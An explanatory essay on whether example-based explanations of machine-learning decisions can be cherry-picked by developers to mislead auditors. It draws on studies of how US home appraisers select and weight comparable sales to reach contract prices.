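# Can example-based explanations of AI decisions be cherry-picked to mislead auditors?

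## What is an example-based explanation, and how do auditors use it?

An example-based explanation justifies an AI system's decision by pointing to other cases. For example, a bank whose model rejects a loan application might show the applicant several similar applications that were also rejected earlier. The usual alternative is a list of features, such as a low income or a short credit history, with a number for how much each one affected the decision. Both belong to explainable AI, the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable.

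People reasoned from examples long before computers. Doctors compare a patient with earlier patients, and property appraisers estimate a house's value from recent sales of similar properties. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes the legal principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment, so a past decision sets a precedent unless the new case differs significantly. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), cites user studies in which people generally found similar cases more convincing than other kinds of explanation.

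A convincing example may still be unrepresentative. Any case resembles many others to some degree, so whoever supplies the examples can often choose among several true ones. An appraiser, for instance, can cite expensive comparable sales or cheap ones. The developer, who builds or runs a model and supplies its explanations, has a similar choice. This freedom matters most when the reader is an auditor, an outside party who checks the model or its explanations on behalf of a regulator, a client or the public.

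### Four explanations of one refused loan

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical applicant, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whose loan a model refuses. If the model learned to make such decisions from training data (a file of past applications and their outcomes), the bank could explain the refusal in four ways.

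It could show her the stored cases closest to hers, perhaps five earlier applicants of about her age and income, all in temporary jobs and all refused. This is a nearest-neighbour explanation, which answers the question "what is similar?" According to Poché and colleagues, such cases can give people confidence in a decision or help them see why a model made a mistake, but they cover only the immediate surroundings of the case. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* adds that an explanation should ideally address why one outcome occurred rather than the other, which readers have to work out for themselves from a set of similar cases.

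A prototype is a case, or part of one, that stands for a whole class. Here the bank would present one past applicant as the typical refusal and invite the woman to see the resemblance. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) describes a version in which an algorithm picks a small set of cases whose overall make-up matches that of the full data as closely as possible, then shows the one nearest to the applicant. Some methods also return "criticisms", the cases that the prototypes represent badly. If a reader sees the prototypes without the criticisms, the class looks more uniform than it is.

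The bank could also name the past applications that did most to shape the model. The direct way to find them is to delete one training example, retrain the model, and measure how much the woman's result changes. Doing this for every example takes far too much computation with a large model, so researchers use an influence score, which estimates the same change without retraining. The top-scoring examples need not resemble her application. The usual formula gives extra weight to examples that the model fits badly, and *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* notes that influence scores tend to pick out outliers.

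The fourth option is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of her own case that would have received a different decision. If she had earned €26,000, held a permanent job and been 31, the model would have approved the loan. This shows what would change the outcome, which is usually what a refused applicant wants to know. Most methods generate an artificial case, because in sparse data the nearest real applicant with the opposite result may be very different from her. Some methods use only real cases.

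Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that if a counterfactual really is the closest case with the opposite decision, the model must also refuse every case closer to the applicant. An auditor who can query the model can test this by submitting such cases. A nearest-neighbour explanation is harder to check, because confirming that a case is the nearest requires access to the example pool, the set of cases from which the examples come.

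### What "closest" means

Finding the applicants closest to a given one requires a way to measure distance. The simplest method treats each applicant as a point in space, with one axis for each feature, such as income or age, and takes the straight-line distance between two points. With raw figures, a gap of €1,000 in income would count a thousand times as much as a gap of one year in age, so the developer rescales the features, typically so that each runs from 0 to 1. A switch from a temporary to a permanent job then counts as 1, while a small pay rise counts as 0.1 or 0.2. The developer chooses these relative weights rather than deriving them from the data, and a different choice can produce different neighbours.

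A deeper problem with measuring distance on the application form is that it doesn't take the model into account. Two applicants may look alike on paper even though the model processes them differently. Many methods therefore measure distance between embeddings. A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers, then converts that list into another, layer by layer, until it produces a decision. An embedding is one of these internal lists, often the last before the output. If two applicants have nearly the same last embedding, the network's final step receives nearly the same input for both, even if their forms differ.

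However, embeddings are hard to interpret because the numbers in them have no names. In an example from Poché and colleagues, a person who sees two red, round objects may conclude that colour made them similar when the model relied on shape. They also report that researchers have not agreed on which space or weighting is best. A developer can therefore choose among several respectable options, with no standard choice to be held to.

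### Built in, or computed afterwards

In some models, the examples are part of the calculation. The simplest case is a classifier that decides by a vote among the five stored applicants most similar to the new one. ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Poché and colleagues describe, works similarly. It stores prototypes that correspond to patches of training images, compares patches of a new image with each prototype, and multiplies the similarity scores by learned weights to choose a class. Changing the prototypes can therefore change the output.

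Most explanations are instead "post-hoc", meaning that an auxiliary method explains a model after its training. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from IBM Research, distinguishes these explanations from models that most people can understand directly. A bank's model might compute the refusal from a few thousand learned parameters without looking up any past applicants. A separate program then searches the files for similar cases. The bank could replace that program and get different examples while still refusing the same people.

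Only a built-in explanation is tied to the decision by construction. For the rest, somebody has to show that the tie exists, and how hard that is depends on the kind of example. Anyone with access to the model can feed a counterfactual into it and see whether the decision flips. Nearest neighbours are harder to verify. Poché and colleagues warn that retrieval methods do not always check whether the model gives the retrieved cases the same decision as the case being explained. Influence scores depend on the training process, and some versions need copies of the model saved during training, so a developer who did not save those copies cannot supply such scores later.

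### What an auditor wants from examples

An auditor might be a regulator's examiner, a consultant or a court-appointed expert. Banks also have internal teams that do similar work on their colleagues' models. In *AI Explainability 360*, a paper on IBM's explanation software, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report what one such team at a large financial institution asked about every model: which features matter most in general, which ones drove a given decision, what minimal change would alter that decision, and "Do similar inputs produce the same decision?" The IBM researchers matched the last question to a method that returns examples.

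An auditor tries to draw conclusions about the model from the answers. If the refused woman's neighbours share her debts and income and little else, the model seems to rely on relevant features. If they include men with the same finances, and the model refused them too, it seems to treat the sexes alike. If the most influential training examples are ordinary loans with correctly recorded outcomes, it seems to have learned from proper data. Each conclusion generalises from a handful of cases to the whole system, which is what a regulator cares about. This is sound only if those cases are representative of the ones left out. Whether they are depends on how the developer picked them, even if every example is true.

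In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and refused to tell her more than it already had. According to heise online's news report *ECJ*, the data it had disclosed rated her creditworthiness as very good, which left the refusal unexplained.

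A Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted the formula, the woman's own data and the value the company had assigned to her on each factor. The expert also wanted a way to verify these: a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, calculated by the same rule. Those are comparison cases, but a calendar selects them and the company does not. (They are also other people's cases, and third parties' personal data became one of the issues before the Court.)

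In its ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely providing an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Telling her this is close to giving her a counterfactual, but one person usually has many counterfactuals. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied a common type of model to the German Credit Dataset, a standard set of loan records with 20 features per person, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

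Whether having so many possible explanations does harm depends on who chooses among them. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it wants its explanations to help, and an engineer hunting for a bug is glad to have a hundred counterfactuals. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated. The bank knows this and writes the explanation itself, so even an honest bank has a reason to choose, from several defensible explanations, the one that is hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. They base that conclusion on feature lists and counterfactuals, and it does not automatically apply to a classifier that decides by its neighbours.

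### Three ways examples can mislead

Examples can be true and still be cherry-picked. Hinns and colleagues describe a loan model, run by Bob, that rejects an applicant named Alice. Bob correctly tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. Bob does not tell her that she would also have got the loan had she identified as male. He had stated a preference for explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given her the gender explanation, which changes only one. Showing an example that the stated rule does not rank first is one form of cherry-picking, and Alice had no way to notice it.

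A developer can also present true examples but misstate how they were chosen or weighted. One counterfactual for the 30-year-old earning €25,000 raises her income to €28,000 and changes her sex to male. Another leaves her sex unchanged but raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and changes her age to 31. A rule of fewest changes selects the first. But a developer who dislikes that result could, after seeing both, claim that the rule was smallest distance on rescaled features, which selects the second because its distance is 1.025 and the first's is 1.044. Both rules are standard in the field, and an auditor who recomputes the distances will find them correct. Similarly, ProtoDash, a method in the IBM software, attaches an importance weight to every case it selects, so a developer could leave the list of cases intact and still mislead by misstating those weights.

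Finally, the developer can alter the model so that an honest procedure yields flattering examples. The best-known demonstration, summarised by Hinns and colleagues, concerns LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for listing important features. Both probe a model with artificial inputs, many of them unlike any real person. Researchers built models that made biased decisions on realistic data but still produced explanations that looked unbiased, because the two methods were in effect examining behaviour that no real applicant would meet. Those results are about feature lists, and whether they carry over has to be checked separately for neighbours, prototypes and influence scores. Where they do, an auditor who reruns the stated procedure on the altered model will get the same flattering examples as the developer.

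## How do property appraisers reach a target value through comparable sales?

Property appraisers choose which comparable sales to cite and how much weight to give each one. Since 2011, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from US lenders, have required appraisers to use a standard electronic format to report the details of every house they value and every sale they rely on. Researchers have used millions of these reports to study what appraisers do when they already know what value the buyer, seller and lender are hoping for.

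### The sales-comparison method

Nearly all US appraisers value homes by the sales-comparison method. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) divides the method into four steps: describe the house, select comparable sales, adjust their prices and weight the results.

The appraiser first visits the house, records its size, rooms and lot, and rates its condition and quality of construction on six-point scales. Then the appraiser looks for sales that match the house in features, location and date, and adjusts each sale price for the remaining differences. If a comparable has a garage and the house doesn't, the appraiser subtracts what a garage is worth. The adjusted prices will still differ, so the appraiser combines them into a single figure, exact to the dollar, in effect by giving each comparable a weight. Appraisers call this last step reconciliation.

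Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $300,000 for a house, and three comparable sales have adjusted prices of $292,000, $298,000 and $304,000. Their simple average is $298,000, which is too low to support the agreed price. But if the appraiser gives the highest figure a weight of one half, the middle one a third and the lowest a sixth, the weighted average is exactly $300,000. Anyone who checks the report will find three real sales of similar houses, and they can't work out the weights from the final value because many other sets of weights also give $300,000.

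An appraiser can properly give comparable sales unequal weights. A sale two doors away is probably better evidence of a property's value than one across town, and there is a statistical case for giving the most similar sales more weight. Every other step also calls for judgement, so it is hard to tell from any single report whether the appraiser worked towards a target.

### Why the appraiser knows the price

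A lender orders an appraisal to check that the house is worth enough to cover the loan if the borrower stops paying. By then the buyer and seller have normally signed a contract, which the lender gives to the appraiser. The Sacramento Appraisal Blog's *Does knowing the contract price give the appraiser a target value* (2015) quotes a rule that requires lenders to provide the complete contract and any later amendments, so that the appraiser can consider how changes affect the value.

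If the appraiser's value matches or exceeds the contract price, the sale can go ahead as planned. If the value falls short, the buyer has to put down more money, pay more for the loan or renegotiate, and the sale may collapse. A collapsed sale hurts brokers and loan officers, whose income depends on completed sales, and the appraiser may face challenges to the appraisal and unpaid extra work. A value slightly too high causes no such trouble at the time, although it leaves the lender with a riskier loan.

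Among 17 million home-purchase loans that Fannie Mae bought between 1992 and 2015, the appraised value was above the purchase price in 64.5%, equal to it in 32.3%, and below it in fewer than 4%. These figures somewhat understate how often appraisals come in low, because a low appraisal can end a sale or lead to a lower price, and then it doesn't appear as a low appraisal on a completed loan.

Before 2009, lenders could choose appraisers directly, and there was evidence that appraisers who gave low values lost business. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, sued eAppraiseIT, a company that managed appraisals for the lender Washington Mutual, for pushing its appraisers to support inflated prices. The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009, bars lenders from influencing appraisals and makes them keep lending and appraising separate. Congress wrote it into the Dodd-Frank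 Act a year later.

The share of appraisals that at least matched the price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015. House prices also fell sharply around 2008, so the code may not explain the whole drop. The code dealt with who could pressure appraisers and did not stop lenders from telling them the price.

### The same house, appraised twice

To measure how knowing the contract price affects an appraisal, researchers need another appraisal of the same house by someone who doesn't know the price. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, three of whom worked at Fannie Mae, found such appraisals among foreclosed homes. When Fannie Mae takes over a house after a foreclosure, it hires a local appraiser to help it market the property, before there is a buyer or a contract price. Once a buyer applies for a mortgage, the lender orders a second appraisal from an appraiser who sees the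 contract. The study covers 8,533 homes that had both appraisals within six months between 2012 and 2015 and were not altered in between. It includes second appraisals for loans that never went through, so the data still include low appraisals.

The table shows how often each group was above the contract price as the appraisal progressed.

| | Appraiser without the contract price | Appraiser with the contract price |
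|---|---|---|
| Average price of selected comparables above contract | 67.7% | 80.7% |
| Average after adjustments above contract | 54.1% | 82.2% |
| Final value at or above contract | 44.7% | 92.7% |
| Final value exactly at contract | 3.0% | 19.2% |

(The study's text gives 81.7% and 44.1% in two places where its charts imply 80.7% and 54.1%. The 44.1% can't be right, because the median uninformed appraiser's adjusted average was 1.1% above the contract price.)

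The gap between the two groups grows from 13 percentage points after selection to 28 after adjustment and 48 in the final value.

Informed appraisers used fewer comparables than uninformed appraisers, 3.8 on average against 6.4, but the sales they picked were only $686 more expensive on average. The main difference was in how the averages were spread around the contract price. The average comparable was within 10% of the contract price in 65.1% of informed appraisals, with a cluster just above it, compared with 48.3% of uninformed appraisals.

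The adjustments affected the average more. Foreclosed homes are often the cheapest in their neighbourhood, so most comparables are better houses, and appraisers need to adjust their prices down. Uninformed appraisers lowered them by about $7,400 on average, and informed appraisers by about $2,400.

The clearest sign that appraisers were aiming for a target is how they weighted the comparables. Informed appraisers nearly always gave more weight to the expensive ones when the average adjusted price fell just short of the contract price, but rarely did so when it met or exceeded that price. Uninformed appraisers showed no such jump. An honest appraiser could reasonably take the contract price into account, since a real buyer's offer is evidence of what a house is worth. But that should lower high estimates as well as raise low ones, and here the estimates mostly moved up.

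The second appraisal was 4.2% higher on average, after adjusting for changes in local house prices. The study's later journal version gives a range of 4.2% to 8.3%. Part of this difference arose in the first step, where informed appraisers described the same house slightly more favourably. When Eriksen and colleagues controlled for the descriptions, the difference fell from 4.2% to 3.1%. But most disagreement about the houses looked more like noise than bias. The two appraisers gave the same quality rating only 60.1% of the time and the same condition rating 55.9% of the time.

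The study is limited because foreclosed homes are unusual and house prices were fairly stable in the years it covers. Eriksen and colleagues compared their second appraisals with 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals and found a similar pattern, with 92.4% of final values at or above the contract price. This suggests that informed appraisers treat ordinary homes in much the same way, but those homes had no uninformed appraisals for comparison.

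The bigger problem is that the two appraisers had different clients. The first worked for an owner who wanted to market a house, and the second for a lender deciding on a loan. The second appraiser knew the price and knew that a low value could stop the sale, and the study can't fully separate the effects of knowing these two things.

An experiment can vary what appraisers know without changing who hires them. In *Price-knowledge-induced bias*, Gallimore and Wolverton (1997) ran one with American appraisers and their British counterparts, called valuers. They concluded that knowing the pending price could bias both groups' values and their choice of comparables, which were not always the "best" ones. This is more direct evidence about how appraisers choose comparables than the foreclosure study, although it comes from an exercise and is nearly thirty years old.

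### Are the weights or the comparables to blame?

In the largest study of the question, *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues examined 6.5 million home-purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2017 and the 25.3 million comparables behind them. The main bias they could identify was in the weights appraisers gave the comparables, which considerably qualifies the common claim that appraisers hit a target by picking the right ones.

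If appraisers had taken a simple average of the adjusted comparables, 74.8% of the homes would have appraised at or above the contract price. The actual share was 92.1%, a difference of 17 percentage points, or over 1.1 million homes. The study describes this as "an additional 23%", which is correct as a relative increase but easy to misread. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted valuation, presents the 23% as the effect of knowing the contract price, but the figure measures only the effect of how appraisers weighted the comparables.

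As in the foreclosure study, appraisers' choices depended on whether the average was high enough. When the average was below the contract price, they valued the property above the average in almost 90% of cases, compared with 15.8% when the average matched or exceeded the contract price. Similarity can't account for this difference, because when the average fell short, the nearest or most similar comparable was priced above it in only about half of cases. The result also barely changed when the researchers controlled for similarity, rounding and the habits of individual appraisers.

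None of this rules out bias in how appraisers select comparables. They reported about 34 potential comparables per home and used an average of 3.9, but the data don't describe the rejected ones, so nobody can tell whether an appraiser passed over better matches.

The study allows a rough comparison with Fannie Mae's automated valuation model, a statistical program that estimates a home's value without an appraiser. The model's estimates were at or above the contract price for 53.7% of the homes, compared with 69.7% for the unadjusted average of the appraisers' chosen comparables. That is a gain of 16 percentage points at the selection stage, almost as large as the gain from weighting. Adjustments added another 5 points. (The study reports 24 points for selection, apparently because it subtracted the share of model estimates that fell below the contract price.)

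However, the selection gain may not be bias. An appraiser who walks through a house can see a new kitchen that the program knows nothing about, and will properly choose comparables with new kitchens. Weights that shift at exactly the contract price are much harder to explain innocently, especially since the appraiser has already adjusted for the visible differences by then. These data are therefore strong evidence of bias in the weights, but they don't prove bias in the selection.

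An auditor who checks only that the comparables are genuine and similar would miss the best-documented form of bias. Eriksen and colleagues recommend that appraisers document and justify their weights, which would at least record the choice. They also suggest reconsidering whether appraisers should see the price, and letting them report a range instead of a single value.

### Misdescribing the comparables

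Appraisers can also reach a higher value in the adjustment step. Mayer and Nothaft (2022), in *Appraisal overvaluation*, found that comparables in appraisals from 2015 and 2016 were generally worth more than the house being appraised. Appraisers readily adjusted cheap comparables upwards but were less likely to adjust expensive ones downwards. Each adjustment may look defensible on its own, and the imbalance appears only across many reports.

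Some adjustments rest on facts that appear to be wrong. If an appraiser describes a comparable as more run-down than it was, the house under appraisal seems to deserve a higher price. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the United States has no national database of property features. But appraisers often reuse a sale in later reports, and they are supposed to describe the property as it was when it sold, so later renovations shouldn't change the description. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu (2024), in *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, therefore compared how the same appraiser described the same sale in different reports, using 28 million property descriptions from 4.6 million loan applications.

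In one study, some appraisers described the same comparable as worse when they needed a higher value, that is, when the contract price exceeded an automated estimate of the home's value. Among appraisers who reused comparables, 31.2% significantly understated at least one feature in more than a tenth of their appraisals, while 19.4% never misreported.

The average distortion was small. In *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, an earlier version of the paper with a smaller sample, Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu report that appraisers listed the same comparable as about four square feet smaller when the contract price was above the automated estimate, and almost nine square feet smaller when it was more than 10% above. Changes in ratings could have larger effects, since the median adjustment for one step on the six-point condition scale was $12,500. Still, for three-quarters of the reused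 comparables, the appraiser reported all seven features the same way every time.

Here the example itself is partly false, which is a different problem from choosing among true examples. It is also easier to prove, because two reports by the same person contradict each other. Eriksen and colleagues note that cherry-picking comparables would arguably be an "easier and less incriminating way" to manipulate an appraisal. They could not confirm or rule this out, again because they couldn't see which sales the appraiser had to choose from.

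### Do appraisers do it on purpose?

An appraiser who sees a price of $300,000 may, without any dishonesty, find the evidence for $300,000 more convincing. That would be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The foreclosure study and many of the patterns in the weights fit this explanation.

The reused comparables are harder to explain as clerical errors, which should not skew in one direction just when the contract price looks too high. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu interpret the pattern as a deliberate strategy by some appraisers, which seems the most natural reading.

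Business relationships also have a small effect. In the study of 6.5 million appraisals, when the comparables averaged below the contract price, appraisers were 1.9 percentage points more likely to reach that price for the loan officer they worked with most often, and 2.4 points more likely for their most frequent broker. Many lenders now order appraisals through management companies, which lowered the chance of reaching the price by 3.3 points. Even with these companies involved, when the comparables' average fell short of the contract price, appraisers valued 68.7% of the homes above that average.

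Some appraisers see confirming the sale price as their job. Gallimore and Wolverton's *The Influence of Clients on the Behaviour of Appraisers and Valuers* (1999) reports a late-1997 survey in which 39.1% of American and 29.5% of British practitioners agreed that their role in mortgage work was to validate the pending sale price. Only about a quarter of those contacted gave usable answers, and the survey predates the 2009 reforms. When asked what they would expect from a client if their value was too low for the loan, the Americans most often said a request to consider other comparable sales. The Dodd-Frank Act still explicitly permits brokers and loan officers to make that request, so someone else may have chosen some of an appraiser's comparables.

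Whatever the motive, these habits make appraisals less useful as a warning of default. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (2021) found that borrowers were more likely to default when the appraised value equaled the contract price. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu found that highly leveraged borrowers were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments if the appraisal reported property features inconsistently.

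### When the comparables fall short

Appraisers can't justify every price they might want. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, reports that between 7% and 9% of appraisals a year came in below the contract price from 2013 to 2020. The share jumped to 15% in 2021 and was 12% in 2022, when house prices were rising fast. In such a market, even the most expensive recent comparables may have sold for too little to support today's price. Zhu (2025) presents evidence that cash sales affect nearby home prices by feeding into later appraisals. That effect should not exist if appraisers could always work around an inconvenient comparable.

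Appraisers can use a time adjustment to raise or lower a comparable's price to reflect how the market has moved since the sale. Doerner and Susin (2024), in *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, examine how appraisers use this option and note that systematic misvaluation persists despite the reforms. The Appraisal Institute disputes this line of research in *Time adjustment research contains multiple flaws* (2024), objecting that time adjustments are difficult where sales are few or prices rise unevenly, and that a value below the contract price may be sensible caution in a hot market. That is a fair point about low values, but it doesn't explain why the weights on comparables change so abruptly at the contract price.

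*Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that learns which comparables to select. Valuation models using its selections performed about as well as those using traditional selection methods, with fewer comparables. The paper does not test human appraisers for bias, but researchers could apply a similar system to all the sales available at the time of an appraisal and compare its list with the appraiser's own, which may make the open question about selection easier to study.

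They would also need current data, but the large US studies described here stop at 2017. NAHB (2026), the US home builders' association, reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced a new appraisal standard on 2 November 2026. There has been little time to learn whether it changes how appraisers choose or weight comparables. Public access to the records is also uncertain. Goldstein and Squires (2026) write in *Fair housing advocacy* that the Trump administration repealed earlier requirements to collect appraisal data, and argue that the new 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act offers a chance to resume collecting it.

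## What counts as cherry-picking an example, and how much freedom does the developer have?

Suppose an appraiser finds ten recent sales that match a house equally well, with prices running from $280,000 to $325,000 in steps of $5,000. The average is $302,500. The appraiser wants to cite only three, and there are 120 ways to choose them. Any three would be real sales with correct prices, but the three cheapest average $285,000 and the three most expensive average $320,000.

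Now suppose the buyer has agreed to pay $310,000. Of the 120 possible sets, 23 average at least that much. An appraiser who picked three sales at random would get one of those sets 19% of the time, so one report that supports the price is little evidence of cherry-picking. With the same odds each time, five such reports in a row would have about a 1 in 3,900 chance of occurring. An auditor who sees many explanations can therefore notice a slant that an applicant who receives only one cannot see.

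The appraiser can clearly choose which sales to show, but picking the three most expensive may not break any rule. To call it cherry-picking, we need a standard for which examples the appraiser should have shown.

### A definition for counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues offer such a standard for counterfactual explanations. The admissible explanations are all those that the models and methods under consideration would produce for a given applicant. Some methods involve chance, and a number called a random seed determines the outcome. Each seed counts as a separate method, so running one program with ten seeds can add ten explanations to the set. A utility function scores every explanation, for instance by how few features it changes, and a tie-breaking rule turns the scores into a strict ranking. An explanation *e* is cherry-picked if rank(*e*) > 1, so the developer must report the top-ranked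 explanation.

In the main example, the set contains five counterfactuals for the refused 30-year-old woman, who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000.

| What would have been different | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000, male | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| €30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
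| €35,000, male, aged 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| €30,000, male, permanent job, aged 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the rule is fewest changes, the developer should tell her that a man earning €28,000 would have got the loan. A developer who wants to hide the role of gender will withhold that and report one of the two counterfactuals that leave her gender alone. (The paper has the developer report the one with €35,000, apparently by mistake, since it changes her gender too.)

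Motive is not part of this definition. A developer has cherry-picked whether they hid the best explanation on purpose or their software stopped searching too early and returned the second-best one.

The definition also assumes that the utility is sound and that the developer settled on it before seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues leave it to each field to decide what is sound, which matters because some counterfactual software lets the developer list the features an explanation may change. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that if the developer takes sensitive features such as gender off the list, the counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination. The developer can then always report the top-ranked explanation and still hide what Bob hid from Alice.

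Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, think a person's right to contest a decision shouldn't depend on which change is ranked smallest. They imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant. By the chosen measure, the smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white, but that counts as a larger change. They argue he should still be able to contest the decision on the ground of race, because any measure of the "smallest" change is debatable.

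They add that checking one protected feature at a time isn't enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, and accept her if she were a white man. With ten such features, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

I find this persuasive as an account of what Kenji is owed. An auditor can still use the ranking to check something narrower that matters to an audit, whether the developer followed its own rule.

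### Choosing the rule afterwards

A developer can get around the definition by looking at all five counterfactuals before announcing its rule, as the last two columns of the table show. If it then chooses distance, the top counterfactual is one that doesn't mention gender.

Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". I will use the more common word, omission, to mean hiding the alternative rules, runs or examples that the developer tried.

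Even the distance rule gives the developer some choice. The paper scales income differences by the range between the lowest income (€25,000) and the highest (€35,000) among the applicant and her five counterfactuals. Adding a counterfactual with €45,000 and a permanent job would double that range, so income differences would count for half as much. The explanation with €28,000 and a change of gender would then come first again, at 1.011 against 1.021. So a counterfactual that the developer would never show anyone can change which of the others ranks first.

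An auditor sees only the stated rule. The auditor can rerun it to confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but can't tell from this whether the developer tried alternatives and left them out. Hinns and colleagues found that such omissions can go unnoticed even when the auditor has the full code.

### From counterfactuals to real examples

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking only for counterfactuals, but the definition extends fairly naturally to neighbours, prototypes and influential training examples. The set of admissible explanations becomes the example pool, such as a bank's 10,000 past applications. The utility becomes closeness to the applicant for neighbours, typicality for prototypes, and an influence score for influential examples. These explanations usually contain several cases, so the developer has to show, for example, the top five instead of only the top one.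 Cherry-picking then means replacing one of those five with a lower-ranked case, or choosing the selection rule after seeing which cases it yields.

In one respect, the definition is easier to apply to real examples than to counterfactuals. An auditor who obtains the bank's pool can compute 10,000 distances and sort them to check whether a better example exists. It is hard to be sure that no better counterfactual exists, because the number of possible counterfactuals is usually enormous and most programs search only some of them.

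Prototypes are harder to rank because many methods choose them as a group that should represent the data well. There are more than 800 quadrillion ways to choose five cases from 10,000, so nobody can rank all the groups.

The definition also can't catch someone who never had a precise rule to depart from. The ten comparables are equally good, so they all tie for first place. Hinns and colleagues accept that any way of breaking a tie is arbitrary and that ties alone don't imply cherry-picking, although they see frequent ties as a sign that the rule is too vague. The appraiser who cites the three most expensive sales has therefore broken no rule, unless there was a tie-breaker such as "most recent first".

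### Seven choices behind one list of examples

A selection rule for real examples involves at least seven choices. The table lists them in roughly the order a developer would make them, each with its closest equivalent in an appraisal.

| Choice | What a bank could vary | Appraiser's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Example pool | All past applicants, or only last year's | Area and period to search for sales |
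| Model version | Which of several equally accurate models to use | None |
| Distance or score | How much job type counts compared with income | Which similarities matter most |
| Number shown | Three cases or ten | Number of comparables |
| Random seed | Which run of a randomised method to keep | None |
| Tie-breaking | Which of two equally close cases comes first | Choice between equally good sales |
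| Description | Which facts and weights to report for each case | Description, adjustment and weighting |

The choice of pool can determine the outcomes of the examples before any ranking begins. If the bank searches only its past refusals, all five neighbours will be refusals, however many similar people it approved. Bordt and colleagues show a related effect with feature lists. They explained the same decision by the same model twice, comparing the person first with their own population group and then with the whole dataset. Changing the comparison data shifted almost all the importance from one feature to another.

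The model version matters because many models can be about equally accurate and still work differently. In *X-Hacking* (2024), Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues used automated software to train models on 23 datasets for an hour each. They kept the models that were more accurate than a standard baseline and checked whether the baseline's most important feature was still in the top three. In about a third of the datasets, it stayed in the top three in every model they kept. In roughly another third, it dropped out in almost all of them. A developer could therefore choose a model for its explanations and truthfully call it accurate, which Sharma and colleagues describe as "lying through omission".

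This freedom has limits. When Sharma and colleagues searched for accurate models that played down a given feature, they found none for 20 of the 92 features they tried. A simulation suggested that the method works only when other features carry some of the same information. They have no evidence that anyone does this in practice, and their experiments concern feature lists, not examples.

Goethals and colleagues show how much an explanation depends on the choice of method and distance measure. They ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Of the others, one changed only the applicant's bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features. A developer could have included any feature in the explanation by switching algorithms.

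The fewer cases a developer shows, the further selection can move the result. If the appraiser cites three of the ten sales, the possible averages span $35,000. With five sales they span $25,000, with nine only $5,000, and citing all ten leaves no choice. A developer can also look at the list before deciding how many cases to show. If the sixth-closest applicant is a man with the same finances as the refused woman, and the model approved him, the bank has a reason to show only the five closest.

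Random seeds are the easiest choice to exploit. Goethals and colleagues note that a developer can rerun a randomised method until it returns a convenient explanation, and that some programs produce several explanations at once to choose from.

Finally, the developer decides how to describe each case. If the bank reports the income and job type of five refused neighbours but not their sex, the reader can't see that all five are women. The bank hasn't falsified any records, whereas the appraisers did when they described the same sale differently in different reports.

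Because these choices multiply, a bank with three plausible pools, four models, three distances, three list lengths and ten seeds can choose from 1,080 procedures. Many will return the same cases, but the bank needs only one that returns the cases it wants.

### Where the comparison with appraisers fails

The biggest difference is that an appraiser's comparables produce the value. If the appraiser changes them, the value changes too. Swapping the cases in an after-the-fact explanation leaves the loan refused, so the developer can affect only what people believe about the decision. (A classifier that decides by a vote among stored cases is closer to an appraisal.)

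This also makes bias harder to measure. Researchers could compare appraisals with the contract price and see the weights shift exactly there, but an explanation has no price to compare it with. On the other hand, a bank normally uses the same software for thousands of applicants and an auditor can rerun it, which isn't possible with an appraiser's separate judgement of each house.

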